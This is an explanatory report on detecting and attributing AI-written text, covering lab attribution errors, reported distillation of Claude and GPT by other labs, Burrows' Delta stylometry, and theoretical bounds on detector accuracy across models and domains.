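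These precision figures also depend on the mix of texts. Every model in the experiment wrote about the same amount, and 21 of the 34 models came from the eight smaller labs. People don't use AI models in those proportions. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI texts, 300 come from each of the three big labs and only 100 from the rest. Fable 5.2 attributed about 18% of the smaller labs' texts to Anthropic and 30% to OpenAI. At those rates, it would add 18 false "Anthropic" answers to 298 correct ones, for a precision of 94%, and its precision for OpenAI would be 91%. So a detector that looks unreliable in a researcher's experiment could look quite dependable to a teacher whose students mostly use the three big labs' chatbots.

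Attribution is more useful for ruling a lab out than for identifying it. Fable 5.2 attributed only two of Claude's 299 texts to someone else, so an essay it attributes to OpenAI is very unlikely to be Claude's, at least if nobody asked Claude to disguise its style.

### What happened to Kimi

The low score on the eight smaller labs combines results that differ between older and newer models. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5, 77% of those by its successor, Kimi K2.6, and none of those by the next release, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, and they did the same with Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

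Alibaba's Qwen models show a similar break between Qwen3.6 27B and Qwen3.8 27B, which have the same number of parameters, but here the detectors mistake the newer model for GPT. They also attribute most of the texts by Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.7, MiniMax M3 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to GPT.

The other detectors' results for the Kimi models are less clear. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by the original Kimi K2, from July 2025, to Claude. It correctly attributed 51% of K2.5's texts to Moonshot, but none of K3's. Argon attributed 93% of K2's texts to Claude. If we had only these two detectors' answers for K2 and K3, we would see no change between the two models.

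### The reported distillation campaigns

A lab that switched to training on Claude's answers might well produce a model like K3. Anthropic and the US government say that several of these labs collected such answers in large quantities.

Anthropic's first detailed accusation, published on 23 February 2026, attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The evidence it describes is account data rather than prose: internet addresses, shared payment methods, and request metadata that in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

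In late June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Desai and colleagues note that Anthropic has named Zhipu too. In October, Anthropic published a post about strengthening its defences against distillation.

CyberScoop lists the six firms in the US agencies' September advisory as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege that DeepSeek has run campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They also allege that Moonshot drew on Claude and GPT from mid-2025, and that Alibaba drew on Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025.

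None of the three labs named in the February accusations had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

Only xAI, an American company, has admitted distilling another lab's models. Musk testified in April 2026, in his court case against OpenAI, that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

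| Newer model | Lab that the detectors mostly name | Reported teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Anthropic | Claude and GPT |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Anthropic | Claude |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | OpenAI | Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax M3 and M3.1 Flash | OpenAI | Claude and GPT-5 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | OpenAI | OpenAI's models |

Every row in the table matches, but a match was easy to get for three of the five labs. Those three are accused of copying both Claude and GPT, so their rows would match if the detectors named either one.

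The sizes of the campaigns fit less well. Of the three that Anthropic described in February, MiniMax's was almost four times as large as Moonshot's, and Alibaba's was supposedly the largest known. If the number of exchanges determined the style, MiniMax's and Alibaba's models should be the ones that detectors mistake for Claude. Instead they mistake them for GPT. (MiniMax M3 did come out in June, some months after the campaign that Anthropic caught, so its training data may have been quite different.)

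The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much of Claude's style a student model picks up, because labs use the exchanges for different things. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student trained with those grades doesn't have to predict Claude's sentences, though it might still drift towards the kind of answers Claude grades highly. Other distillers ask for practice tasks for reinforcement learning. MiniMax mainly wanted coding and tool use, and a model could learn a lot about calling software tools without learning Claude's prose style.

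The agencies say Moonshot's campaign began in mid-2025, before Kimi K2.5 came out, yet Fable 5.2 had little trouble recognising K2.5 as Moonshot's. Perhaps Moonshot used much more of the material for K3, or used it at a later stage of training. There isn't enough public information to tell which, or whether the material is responsible at all.

### Do the detectors just fall back on a famous name?

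A simpler explanation is that a detector must name some model even when it has never seen the one that wrote the text, and "Claude" and "GPT" are the obvious guesses. Desai and colleagues think this accounts for most of the open models' texts that detectors attribute to Claude. The explanations given for those texts mention few of the traits that distinguish Claude from other models.

The timing fits this explanation too. Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff is June 2026. Qwen3.6 27B came out before it, in April, and Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 came out after it, in August. A detector that could recognize only each lab's older models could produce the same sudden break even if the labs' styles had barely changed.

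But the detectors still recognised new models from the big labs. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 all came out after June, and Fable 5.2 attributed at least 97% of each model's texts to Anthropic. Some of those attributions could be lucky guesses, since "Anthropic" is one of its default answers, but guessing can't explain why it also got every OpenAI and Google text right. Opus 5.5 likewise recognised the labs behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it. It seems a detector can identify the lab behind an unfamiliar model if the lab keeps roughly the same style. So if K3 had written like K2.5, Fable 5.2 should have named Moonshot at least some of the time.

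In their explanations, all three detectors found Claude's dry wit in texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 also noted Claude's habits of returning to the opening at the end and closing on a quotation, and Argon noted Claude's spaced dashes and asides in parentheses. The detectors found these traits far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models.

Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most of the original Kimi K2's texts to Claude, but they listed far fewer of Claude's traits when they did so. The wrong attribution alone wasn't enough to make them list those traits, which counts against the objection that a detector will list Claude's traits once it has decided a text is Claude's.

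Detectors mistake Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and the two MiniMax models for GPT. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 found several of GPT's traits in these models' texts, and hardly any of Claude's.

### Burrows' Delta

Stylometry offers a better method because a famous name can't bias its results. Burrows' Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002, measures how much two sets of texts differ in their use of very common words such as "the", "and" and "but". These words occur in texts on any topic, and writers choose them with little thought.

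The raw frequencies aren't directly comparable. "The" is so common that an ordinary fluctuation in its frequency would swamp a large change in "but". Delta therefore converts each frequency into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the whole collection:

$$z_i(A) = \frac{f_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $f_i(A)$ is how often word $i$ occurs in the texts of writer $A$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the word's average frequency and standard deviation across all the writers. Delta is the average gap between two writers' z-scores over $n$ words:

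$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right|.$$

A small Delta means that two writers use common words in similar proportions. Suppose there are two possible teachers, and a lab has released an old and a new version of its own model. These invented frequencies are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Teacher A | Teacher B | Old version | New version |
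|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 5 | 45 (−1.0) | 55 (+1.0) | 52.5 (+0.5) | 46 (−0.8) |
| and | 28 | 4 | 34 (+1.5) | 24 (−1.0) | 26 (−0.5) | 32 (+1.0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (+1.5) | 4 (−1.0) | 5 (0.0) | 6 (+1.0) |

The old version's z-scores differ from Teacher A's by 1.5, 2.0 and 1.5, so its Delta from Teacher A is 1.67. Its Delta from Teacher B is 0.67. The new version's Delta is 0.40 from Teacher A and 1.93 from Teacher B. Between the two releases, the model moved from near Teacher B to very near Teacher A. Three words are far too few for a real analysis, and scholars commonly use a hundred or more.

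The Delta calculation uses no information about which lab is famous or when a model came out. If K3 had kept Moonshot's old style and the detectors were just guessing, Delta should show no particular movement towards Claude. Desai and colleagues therefore ran a stylometric analysis, which showed the same shifts as the detectors' answers.

The remaining possible explanation is convergence. Models from many labs have recently moved towards the dense, clipped prose described in the previous section. If Claude and GPT adopted this style first, a model that adopted it later would come to resemble them without copying either. To test this, the researchers removed the dense style from the comparison, and the shifts remained.

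A general trend also does not easily explain why the models moved in different directions. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 moved towards Claude, while Grok, Qwen and MiniMax moved towards GPT. Three of the detectors can still distinguish Claude from GPT almost every time, so those two have not merged.

The resemblance is probably real, at least for the models in the table above, and it is more specific than a general trend in style. Distillation would produce this pattern, and it's hard to think of a simpler explanation for K3. But Delta measures only how similar two styles are, so it can't show how they became similar. The similarity could also have other causes from the previous section, such as Claude's answers appearing in an ordinary web crawl or two labs rewarding similar answers. Desai and colleagues say only that the errors are "consistent with" the public reports, and they think the detectors'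 greater exposure to the big labs' text probably also contributes to the gap.

Comparing token probabilities would be more direct. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so a researcher could use Rawat and colleagues' method to check whether K3 assigns higher probabilities to Claude's answers than an earlier Kimi did, and whether the increase is larger than for GPT's answers.

### Attribution inside a detector that never learned it

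Prompted detectors have information about Claude and GPT from their training data, including the names, but a detector trained specifically for the task might have none. Pangram's is trained to estimate the extent to which a text is AI-written, without labels for which model wrote each AI text. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) examined how version 3.3.2 represents documents internally and were surprised to find that texts from the same model family clustered together.

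The detector is itself a language model that processes text through a stack of layers. At every second layer, the researchers saved a summary of each document as a list of 5,120 numbers, and they trained a linear probe on each layer's lists. A linear probe is a simple classifier. For each possible answer, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Because the probe is so simple, a high score means that the detector had already computed the distinction and stored it in an accessible form.

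The test used 500 texts from each of six model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek). The probe was trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. At the best layer, it identified the right family 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

The 91% isn't comparable with Fable 5.2's 59.9%. The probe chose among six families and was trained on labelled examples of each, while Fable 5.2 could name any lab and had no labelled examples. The texts also came from the same pool as Pangram's training data. The newest models in the study were from the end of 2025, and it included none of the models that Fable 5.2 confuses with Claude or GPT. Still, the result shows that text from those six families differed enough for a detector to pick up the differences while being trained to do something else.

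It doesn't always happen, though. Masrour and colleagues repeated the test on two earlier versions. In version 3.1, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and stayed high, as it did in 3.3.2. In version 3.2, it began to fall after the twelfth layer, and the clusters were blurrier. Yet version 3.2 was better than 3.1 at telling human text from AI text in the company's own tests, so that task evidently didn't require the lost information about which lab's model wrote a text.

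## Does a shared style make AI text easier to separate from human text?

Pangram's version 3.2 shows that a detector can identify AI text without knowing which model wrote it. There are reasonable arguments for and against the idea that detection gets easier when models write alike.

One argument is that a shared style makes detection easier because copied models cluster. If Kimi K3 writes much like Claude, a detector that has learned Claude's habits has already learned most of K3's, and thirty models may amount to three or four styles. The opposing argument is that every new model family widens the range of text a detector has to flag. A wider range is more likely to include text a person might have written, so the detector has to either miss some AI text or wrongly flag more human text.

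Probability theory partly answers this question. How easily AI text can be separated from human text depends much less on the number of models than on how their text differs from human writing.

### Evidence for clusters, and a caution

Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, measured how tightly AI and human texts cluster, using the cosine distance between their embeddings, which runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). On average, two AI texts were 0.30 apart, two human texts 0.47, and an AI text and a human text 1.60. They also built a detector that learns only what AI text looks like. One version draws a sphere around the embeddings of AI texts and treats everything outside it as human. Their best result on this collection was an AUROC of 0.983, with a false positive rate of 8.9% at 95% recall.

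The gap was much smaller in a second collection, which contained texts altered to fool detectors. Two human texts there were 0.87 apart on average, while a human text and an AI text were 0.79 apart. The sphere also shows how the widening argument could be right, because a sphere big enough to hold two distant clusters of AI text also holds everything between them, including any human writing there.

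Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, ran into a version of this problem. Their detector learns a similarity measure $k$ and uses it to compute the gap between human texts $X$ and AI texts $Y$:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(X,X') + k(Y,Y') - 2k(X,Y)\big].$$

As they added source models to the training data, the measured gap grew, but it also fluctuated far more, and detection became unreliable. They traced this to the middle term, which rewards the network for making all AI texts look alike. The rules that pull together text from very different models can scatter the human texts. When they dropped that term from training, the fluctuations mostly went away. The models were old (GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo and ChatGPT), but a detector for newer models can probably also cover several styles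 without forcing them into one cluster.

Similarity among models doesn't help a detector if people write the same way. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request for time metaphors, 80.5% of the models' answers used a river. A river metaphor would be a strong clue that a model wrote the text if one person in ten used it, but worthless if four in five did. The useful measurement is therefore the distance between AI text and human text, and similarity among models matters only if it changes that distance.

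### The limit for a single model

The total variation distance, TV for short, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of texts. For a model's texts $M$ and human texts $H$,

$$\text{TV}(M,H) = \max_A |M(A) - H(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |M(x) - H(x)|.$$

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains total variation distance (TV) through overlap. Each possible text has one probability under the human distribution and another under the AI distribution. The overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each text, and TV is 1 minus the overlap. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, even the best possible detector misclassifies a share of texts equal to half the overlap, because some texts could have come from either source.

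Any detector with a fixed threshold amounts to a set $A$ of texts that it flags. Its recall is $M(A)$ and its false positive rate is $H(A)$, so recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, draw the highest ROC curve this allows, with recall capped at 1, and compute the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{\text{TV}^2}{2}.$$

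A TV of 0.5 gives a ceiling of 0.875, and a TV of 0.9 gives 0.995. These ceilings are generous. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that an AI distribution can reach them, but the one they construct is strange. It never produces the most common human texts, produces the rarer ones exactly as often as humans do, and puts the rest of its probability on texts no human would write.

In a more ordinary case, the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for human texts and one for AI texts. The last two columns below show this report's own calculation for that case.

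| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives | AUROC with bell curves | Recall at 1% false positives with bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% | 0.640 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 0.830 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 0.990 | 83% |

Even at a TV of 0.9, this kind of detector misses one in six AI texts, and it does so at a false positive rate that many universities would consider too high.

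Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as models improve, because a better model should imitate human text more closely. They estimated the distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2. Because there are too many possible texts to count, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared short sequences of group labels. The distance was smaller for larger models. They found the same pattern in small networks trained on artificial text, where they could compute TV exactly.

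But GPT-2 was trained only to continue web text. Today's assistants get much more training after that, which can make their prose less like ordinary writing, as it did in the Olmo models. A lab that rewards answers for being correct, short or pleasing isn't trying to make them as close as possible to human text, so the GPT-2 trend is little evidence of whether Claude's or GPT's writing is becoming more like human writing.

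### Longer texts and repeated samples

A small TV doesn't have to mean that detection is hopeless. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector often sees more than one sample. If it gets $n$ independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast:

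$$\text{TV}_n = 1 - e^{-nC + o(n)}.$$

$C$ is the Chernoff information, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and $o(n)$ stands for terms that become negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows.

As an invented example, suppose 55% of a model's sentences contain some construction, compared with 45% of human sentences. For one sentence, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1 and the AUROC ceiling is 0.595, barely better than guessing. If the sentences are independent, TV rises to about 0.39 for 25 sentences, 0.68 for 100, and 0.96 for 400, where the AUROC ceiling is 0.999.

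According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed for an AUROC of $\epsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If a new model halves the distance between its text and human text, a detector needs about four times as much text to do equally well. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

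They also estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, but this result is less convincing. With only 500 passages in each set, hardly any six-word sequence would appear in both, so two sets of human writing would also look very different by this measure.

Sadasivan and colleagues object that the samples usually aren't independent. Sentences in an essay share a topic and an author, and a teacher can't ask a student for ten more essays. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent sentences, but it requires more text the more strongly the sentences depend on one another. Schnell points out that extra text can never make the best detector worse, but it may not reduce the error to zero.

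Suppose one person in a hundred writes exactly as the model does. Any detector that catches all of the model's essays will also flag everything by that person, so TV can't exceed 0.99, however long the essays are. The reply works best for something like a social media account with hundreds of posts, and less well for a single essay.

### Many models at once

Everything so far concerns one model, while a real detector has to deal with dozens, and its users care about the one it handles worst. The relevant theorem is older than language models. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, attribute it to Kraft, who published it in 1955 and credited Lucien Le Cam. For human text $H$ and models $M_1, \dots, M_m$, it gives

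$$\min_D\Big[\text{FPR}(D) + \max_j \text{miss}_j(D)\Big] = 1 - \min_w \text{TV}\Big(H, \sum_j w_j M_j\Big).$$

The left side is the lowest possible sum of the false positive rate and the highest miss rate on any model. On the right, the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, so $\sum_j w_j M_j$ is a mixture of texts in which each model wrote a certain share. The minimum is reached at the shares that make the mixture most similar to human text. The theorem requires a technical condition that text always meets, because there are only countably many finite strings. It also allows the detector to decide borderline texts by a weighted coin flip.

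One half of the theorem is easy. If a detector misses at most 5% of every model's texts, it misses at most 5% of any pile made from them. So its worst-case performance can't beat that of the best detector for the hardest pile. The harder half shows that some detector does that well. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) uses a closely related bound, which says that at least one of any detector's two error rates must be at least half the lowest possible sum of the two.

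A hypothetical detector that checks only whether a text contains a dash illustrates the effect of adding models. In this example, dashes appear in 30% of human texts, 90% of model A's texts and 80% of model B's.

| Models to cover | Dash rate of the nearest mixture | TV from human text | Lowest sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90%) and B (80%) | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Add C (85%) | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
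| Add D (60%) | 60% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Add E (10%) | 30% | 0 | 1 |

Adding Model C, or a thousand models like it, changes nothing because they fall between two models that the detector already covers. Model D makes detection harder because it writes more like people. Model E uses fewer dashes than people do, while D uses more, and a mix of two D texts for every three E texts has exactly the human dash rate. A detector could catch E alone by flagging texts without dashes, but no rule based on dashes works for both D and E.

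So a new model matters only if it brings the mixture nearest to human text even closer to it. A model like E is less of a threat to real detectors because they use many features at once. For the mixture to match human writing, E would have to offset the other models' habits in every combination of features.

A shared style helps separate AI text from human text. If most models depart from human writing in the same direction, a mixture of their text is not much closer to human writing than the closest single model's text is. The stylometric footprint study found roughly this pattern in lexical diversity, with GPT-OSS 120B as the exception.

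The following argument about distillation is an original derivation from the theorem. Suppose a developer trains a student on pooled answers from several teachers that a detector already covers. The student that minimises the cross-entropy exactly reproduces the pool's distribution, which is a mixture of the teachers' distributions. A perfect student therefore makes the detector's task no harder. If the student's distribution differs from the pool's by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$, the lowest possible sum of errors rises by at most $\varepsilon$.

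The clustering argument therefore holds for models that closely copy their teacher, while the widening argument holds for models whose style moves towards human writing or past it. A lab can build the second kind of model with or without a teacher.

### From teacher to student

The theorem describes the best possible detector, which nobody has. A university or magazine wants to know whether the detector it bought last year will detect text written by a student model released today.

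There is a simple answer, again an original derivation. Suppose a detector computes some features $f(x)$ of a text and labels the text human if they fall in a region $R$. Its miss rate on a model is the probability that the model's features land in $R$. TV is the largest difference in probability for any region, so for a teacher $T$ and a student $S$,

$$|\text{miss}(S) - \text{miss}(T)| \le \text{TV}\big(f(S), f(T)\big).$$

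Sadasivan and colleagues have a corollary with the same inequality, but they use it to compare a model with human writers.

The earlier example, in which the student learned to open its answers as its teacher does, illustrates the bound. A detector that checks only the first word and flags any answer that opens with "Certainly" or "Here" would miss the 10% of the teacher's answers that open with "You".

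| Training steps | TV between the opening words of student and teacher | Miss rate on the student | Difference from the teacher's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 70% | 60 points |
| 1 | 0.48 | 52% | 42 points |
| 2 | 0.38 | 39% | 29 points |
| 5 | 0.11 | 20% | 10 points |
| 10 | 0.03 | 13% | 3 points |

The same detector identified more of the student's text because the student's writing had become more like that of a model it could already detect. Its false positive rate stayed the same because the threshold and the human texts had not changed.

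Classifier accuracy gives a rough estimate of the total variation distance (TV) between real models. With equal numbers of texts from two sources, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+\text{TV})/2$. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished Llama from Gemma with 96.5% accuracy before both models trained on ChatGPT's dialogues, and 59.8% afterward. If those classifiers were close to the best possible, TV fell from about 0.93 to about 0.20. The miss rates of a detector that used the same information could then differ by at most 20 percentage points between the two students, compared with 93 before training. The 0.20 estimate may be too low, because a better classifier might have found a larger distance.

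Theory also gives some reason to expect a student to end up close to its teacher. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that a model trained to predict the next token can become indistinguishable from its training text to any detector of limited size that examines $k$ tokens at a time. Roughly, if such a detector could tell the two apart, a developer could use it to reweight the model's output and lower the training loss. Once a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by much, no such detector exists.

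Under the theorem, a student trained on a teacher's answers comes to write like the teacher. The theorem also supports Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism about detection when the training text is human writing, because the model then comes to write like people. The proof covers recurrent networks, an older design than those behind today's chatbots, and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss. A student fine-tuned on a few thousand answers may end with a much higher loss.

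### Why the bound fails for whole documents

The transfer bound uses the distance between the features a detector reads. It would be more convenient to use the distance between the models themselves, since that would cover every detector at once. Developers even have a natural way to measure it, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely tied to the training loss. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a bound on TV:

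$$\text{TV}(T,S) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(T\,\|\,S)}.$$

The KL divergence between documents is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Suppose a student differs from its teacher by an average of only 0.01 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Tokens in the document | KL divergence | Pinsker's bound on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
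| 100 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.99998 |

Total variation distance (TV) can't exceed 1, so Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound from 200 tokens on. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter once the KL divergence passes about 1.594 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, $\sqrt{1-e^{-\text{KL}}}$, stays below 1 but is no more useful for a text as long as an ordinary essay.

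A better inequality probably wouldn't make the idea work. The reply by Chakraborty and colleagues applies to any two sources, so longer texts make it easier to tell a student from its teacher as well as a model from a person. The true distance between the student's and teacher's documents may be close to 1.

Limiting what the detector reads does help. For a detector that judges only the next $k$ tokens, given everything before them, Cao and Vempala bound the average difference by

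$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\,\text{KL}(T\,\|\,S)},$$

where $n$ is the document's length. In the example above, the bound is 0.22 for a window of 10 tokens, whether the document has 200 tokens or 20,000. But most detectors add up evidence from the whole text, and this bound doesn't cover them.

A detector can still work on the student when the distance between teacher and student is large. Suppose a detector averages a score over all the tokens in a text and labels the text as AI if the result is above 0.5. On average, human texts score 0, the teacher's texts 1.0 and the student's 0.8. The scores of 100-token texts have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length. These numbers are invented, and the results are an original calculation.

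| Tokens | TV between the scores of teacher and student | Miss rate on the teacher | Miss rate on the student | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 15.9% | 27.4% | 15.9% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| 2,500 | 0.68 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

As the texts get longer, the two models become easier to tell apart, but the detector also catches both of them more often. Their scores differ but fall on the same side of the detector's threshold. The transfer bound can guarantee that a detector will work on a student model, but it can't be used to predict that a detector will fail.

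### Thirty tests or three

The widening argument is most convincing when a detector is really a bundle of separate tests. Suppose a company builds one test for each of 30 model families, with a false positive rate of 0.1% each, and flags a text if any test does. If the tests err independently, the share of human texts that it flags is

$$1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 2.96\%.$$

If the 30 families fall into three clusters and one test per cluster is enough, the share of human essays falsely flagged is $1 - 0.999^3 \approx 0.30\%$, or about 30 in 10,000 instead of 296. To bring the total back to 0.1% with 30 tests, the company would have to set each test's false positive rate to about 0.0033%, and each test would then miss more AI text.

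Assuming the tests are independent gives a total false positive rate close to the worst case. The total would be exactly 3% if no human text ever set off two tests, and 0.1% if the same texts set off all 30. Tests for models that share a style detect similar habits, so they should tend to flag the same people. A shared style would therefore hold down false positives even if the company never noticed the clusters and kept all 30 tests.

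A detector trained on all the families together can avoid this problem. Its developers can set a single threshold on human texts that fixes the total false positive rate at 0.1%. Covering more families may then make the detector miss more AI text, but the theorem about mixtures limits how much more it has to miss.

### What the theory leaves out

The formulas above treat human writing as one distribution. Schnell argues that no such distribution exists, since a mathematician proving a lemma writes differently from a novelist on the fifteenth draft of a paragraph. He says a detector faces "two moving families", because human writing changes as well as AI writing.

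Larsson and colleagues' theorem also covers several groups of human writers. The lowest possible sum of the worst false positive rate and the worst miss rate then depends on the distance between the closest pair of mixtures, one of human groups and one of models. If one group of writers in the dash example uses dashes in 75% of its texts, the distance to model B falls from 0.5 to 0.05, although no model has changed. The makers of a detector may never notice this if their data includes nobody from that group. Zeng and colleagues prove that a classifier can be almost optimal on the human texts in its training data and do far worse on a broader range of human writing, so they chose to model only AI text.

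TV also doesn't measure how hard a detector is to find. A chatbot picks its tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. In principle, a detector could try every seed and check whether any of them reproduces the text. This would take an impossible amount of computing, but the detector would almost never be wrong, because a person is very unlikely to write one of those exact texts by chance. The true TV is therefore close to 1.

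Sadasivan and colleagues deal with this by defining a computational version of TV, which counts only differences that a reasonably fast program can find. Their AUROC bound still holds with this version, but nobody can calculate computational TV for real models either. If a detector misses most of a new model's texts, the model may have moved closer to human writing, or the detector may be relying on the wrong features. Retraining the detector on the new model's texts can help distinguish these explanations. If the misses disappear while the false positive rate stays the same, the texts were already separable from human writing.

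## How well do detectors recognise models they were not trained on?

A detector trained on text from several model families often catches text from a new one almost as well, as long as the human texts resemble those in its training data. When the kind of writing also changes, the same detector can fail badly, mostly by labelling human text as AI.

Researchers can't test a detector on models that don't exist yet, so they leave an existing model's texts out of the training data and then test the detector on those texts. They can also leave out a whole model family, or a domain, meaning a topic or kind of writing such as restaurant reviews.

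| Left out of training | New in the test | Errors that can rise at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Its texts, though related models may remain in training | Misses |
| A model family | Texts by every model in the family | Misses |
| A domain | Human and AI texts of that kind | Misses and false positives |
| A family and a domain | All of the above | Misses and false positives |
| A whole benchmark | Often models, domains, prompts, text lengths and human writers together | Misses and false positives |

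At a fixed threshold, a detector's false positive rate depends only on the human texts it is tested on. A new model therefore can't change the rate, though it may change in a new domain, where the human texts are different.

The 2024 benchmark MAGE contains 437,000 texts by people and 27 models, across ten domains. In four of its eight tests, the texts come from models or domains, or both, that are missing from the training data. RAID, also from 2024, contains six million AI texts by eleven models. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that detectors did much worse on RAID when the decoding method (the rule for picking tokens) changed, or when someone had altered the text to fool them.

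### A plain detector on familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers who publish a benchmark often release a specialised detector with it and compare that detector with one that OpenAI released in 2019 to catch GPT-2. Shen and colleagues thought this comparison was too easy, so they instead trained their plain RoBERTa detector on each benchmark's own data.

RoBERTa did about as well as the specialised detectors or better. On IntelLabs, a collection of peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, RoBERTa detected 100% of GPT-4o's reviews and the specialised detector 63.5%. RoBERTa also did better on reviews by Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which neither detector had seen in training. On MIRAGE, a benchmark of generated, polished and rewritten text, the larger version of RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.963, against 0.934 for the specialised detector. On MAGE it came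 within 1.3 points of a detector that can process eight times as much of each text.

The researchers then tested each detector on the other benchmarks. FAID, the fourth, consists of academic writing. This table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
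| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

These figures overstate how well detectors work in practice, because they are based on a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the new benchmark. A teacher with an unfamiliar kind of essay cannot find that threshold without a large set of essays known to be human-written.

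The detector in the bottom row was trained on only 1,000 texts, half of them human and half polished by GPT-3.5. It still detected 78.4% of MIRAGE's test texts, which come from 17 models, and 89.1% of the IntelLabs peer reviews, which come from five models it was not trained on. On FAID it detected only 4.2%. FAID's AI texts come from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama families, and three of those four families also produced some of the IntelLabs peer reviews, so unfamiliar models are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop.

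Unfamiliar models probably do make MAGE harder for detectors, since it includes many models from before ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2019 detector caught 19.7% of MAGE's AI texts, more than any of the three new detectors trained on other benchmarks. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between MAGE's models and GPT-2.

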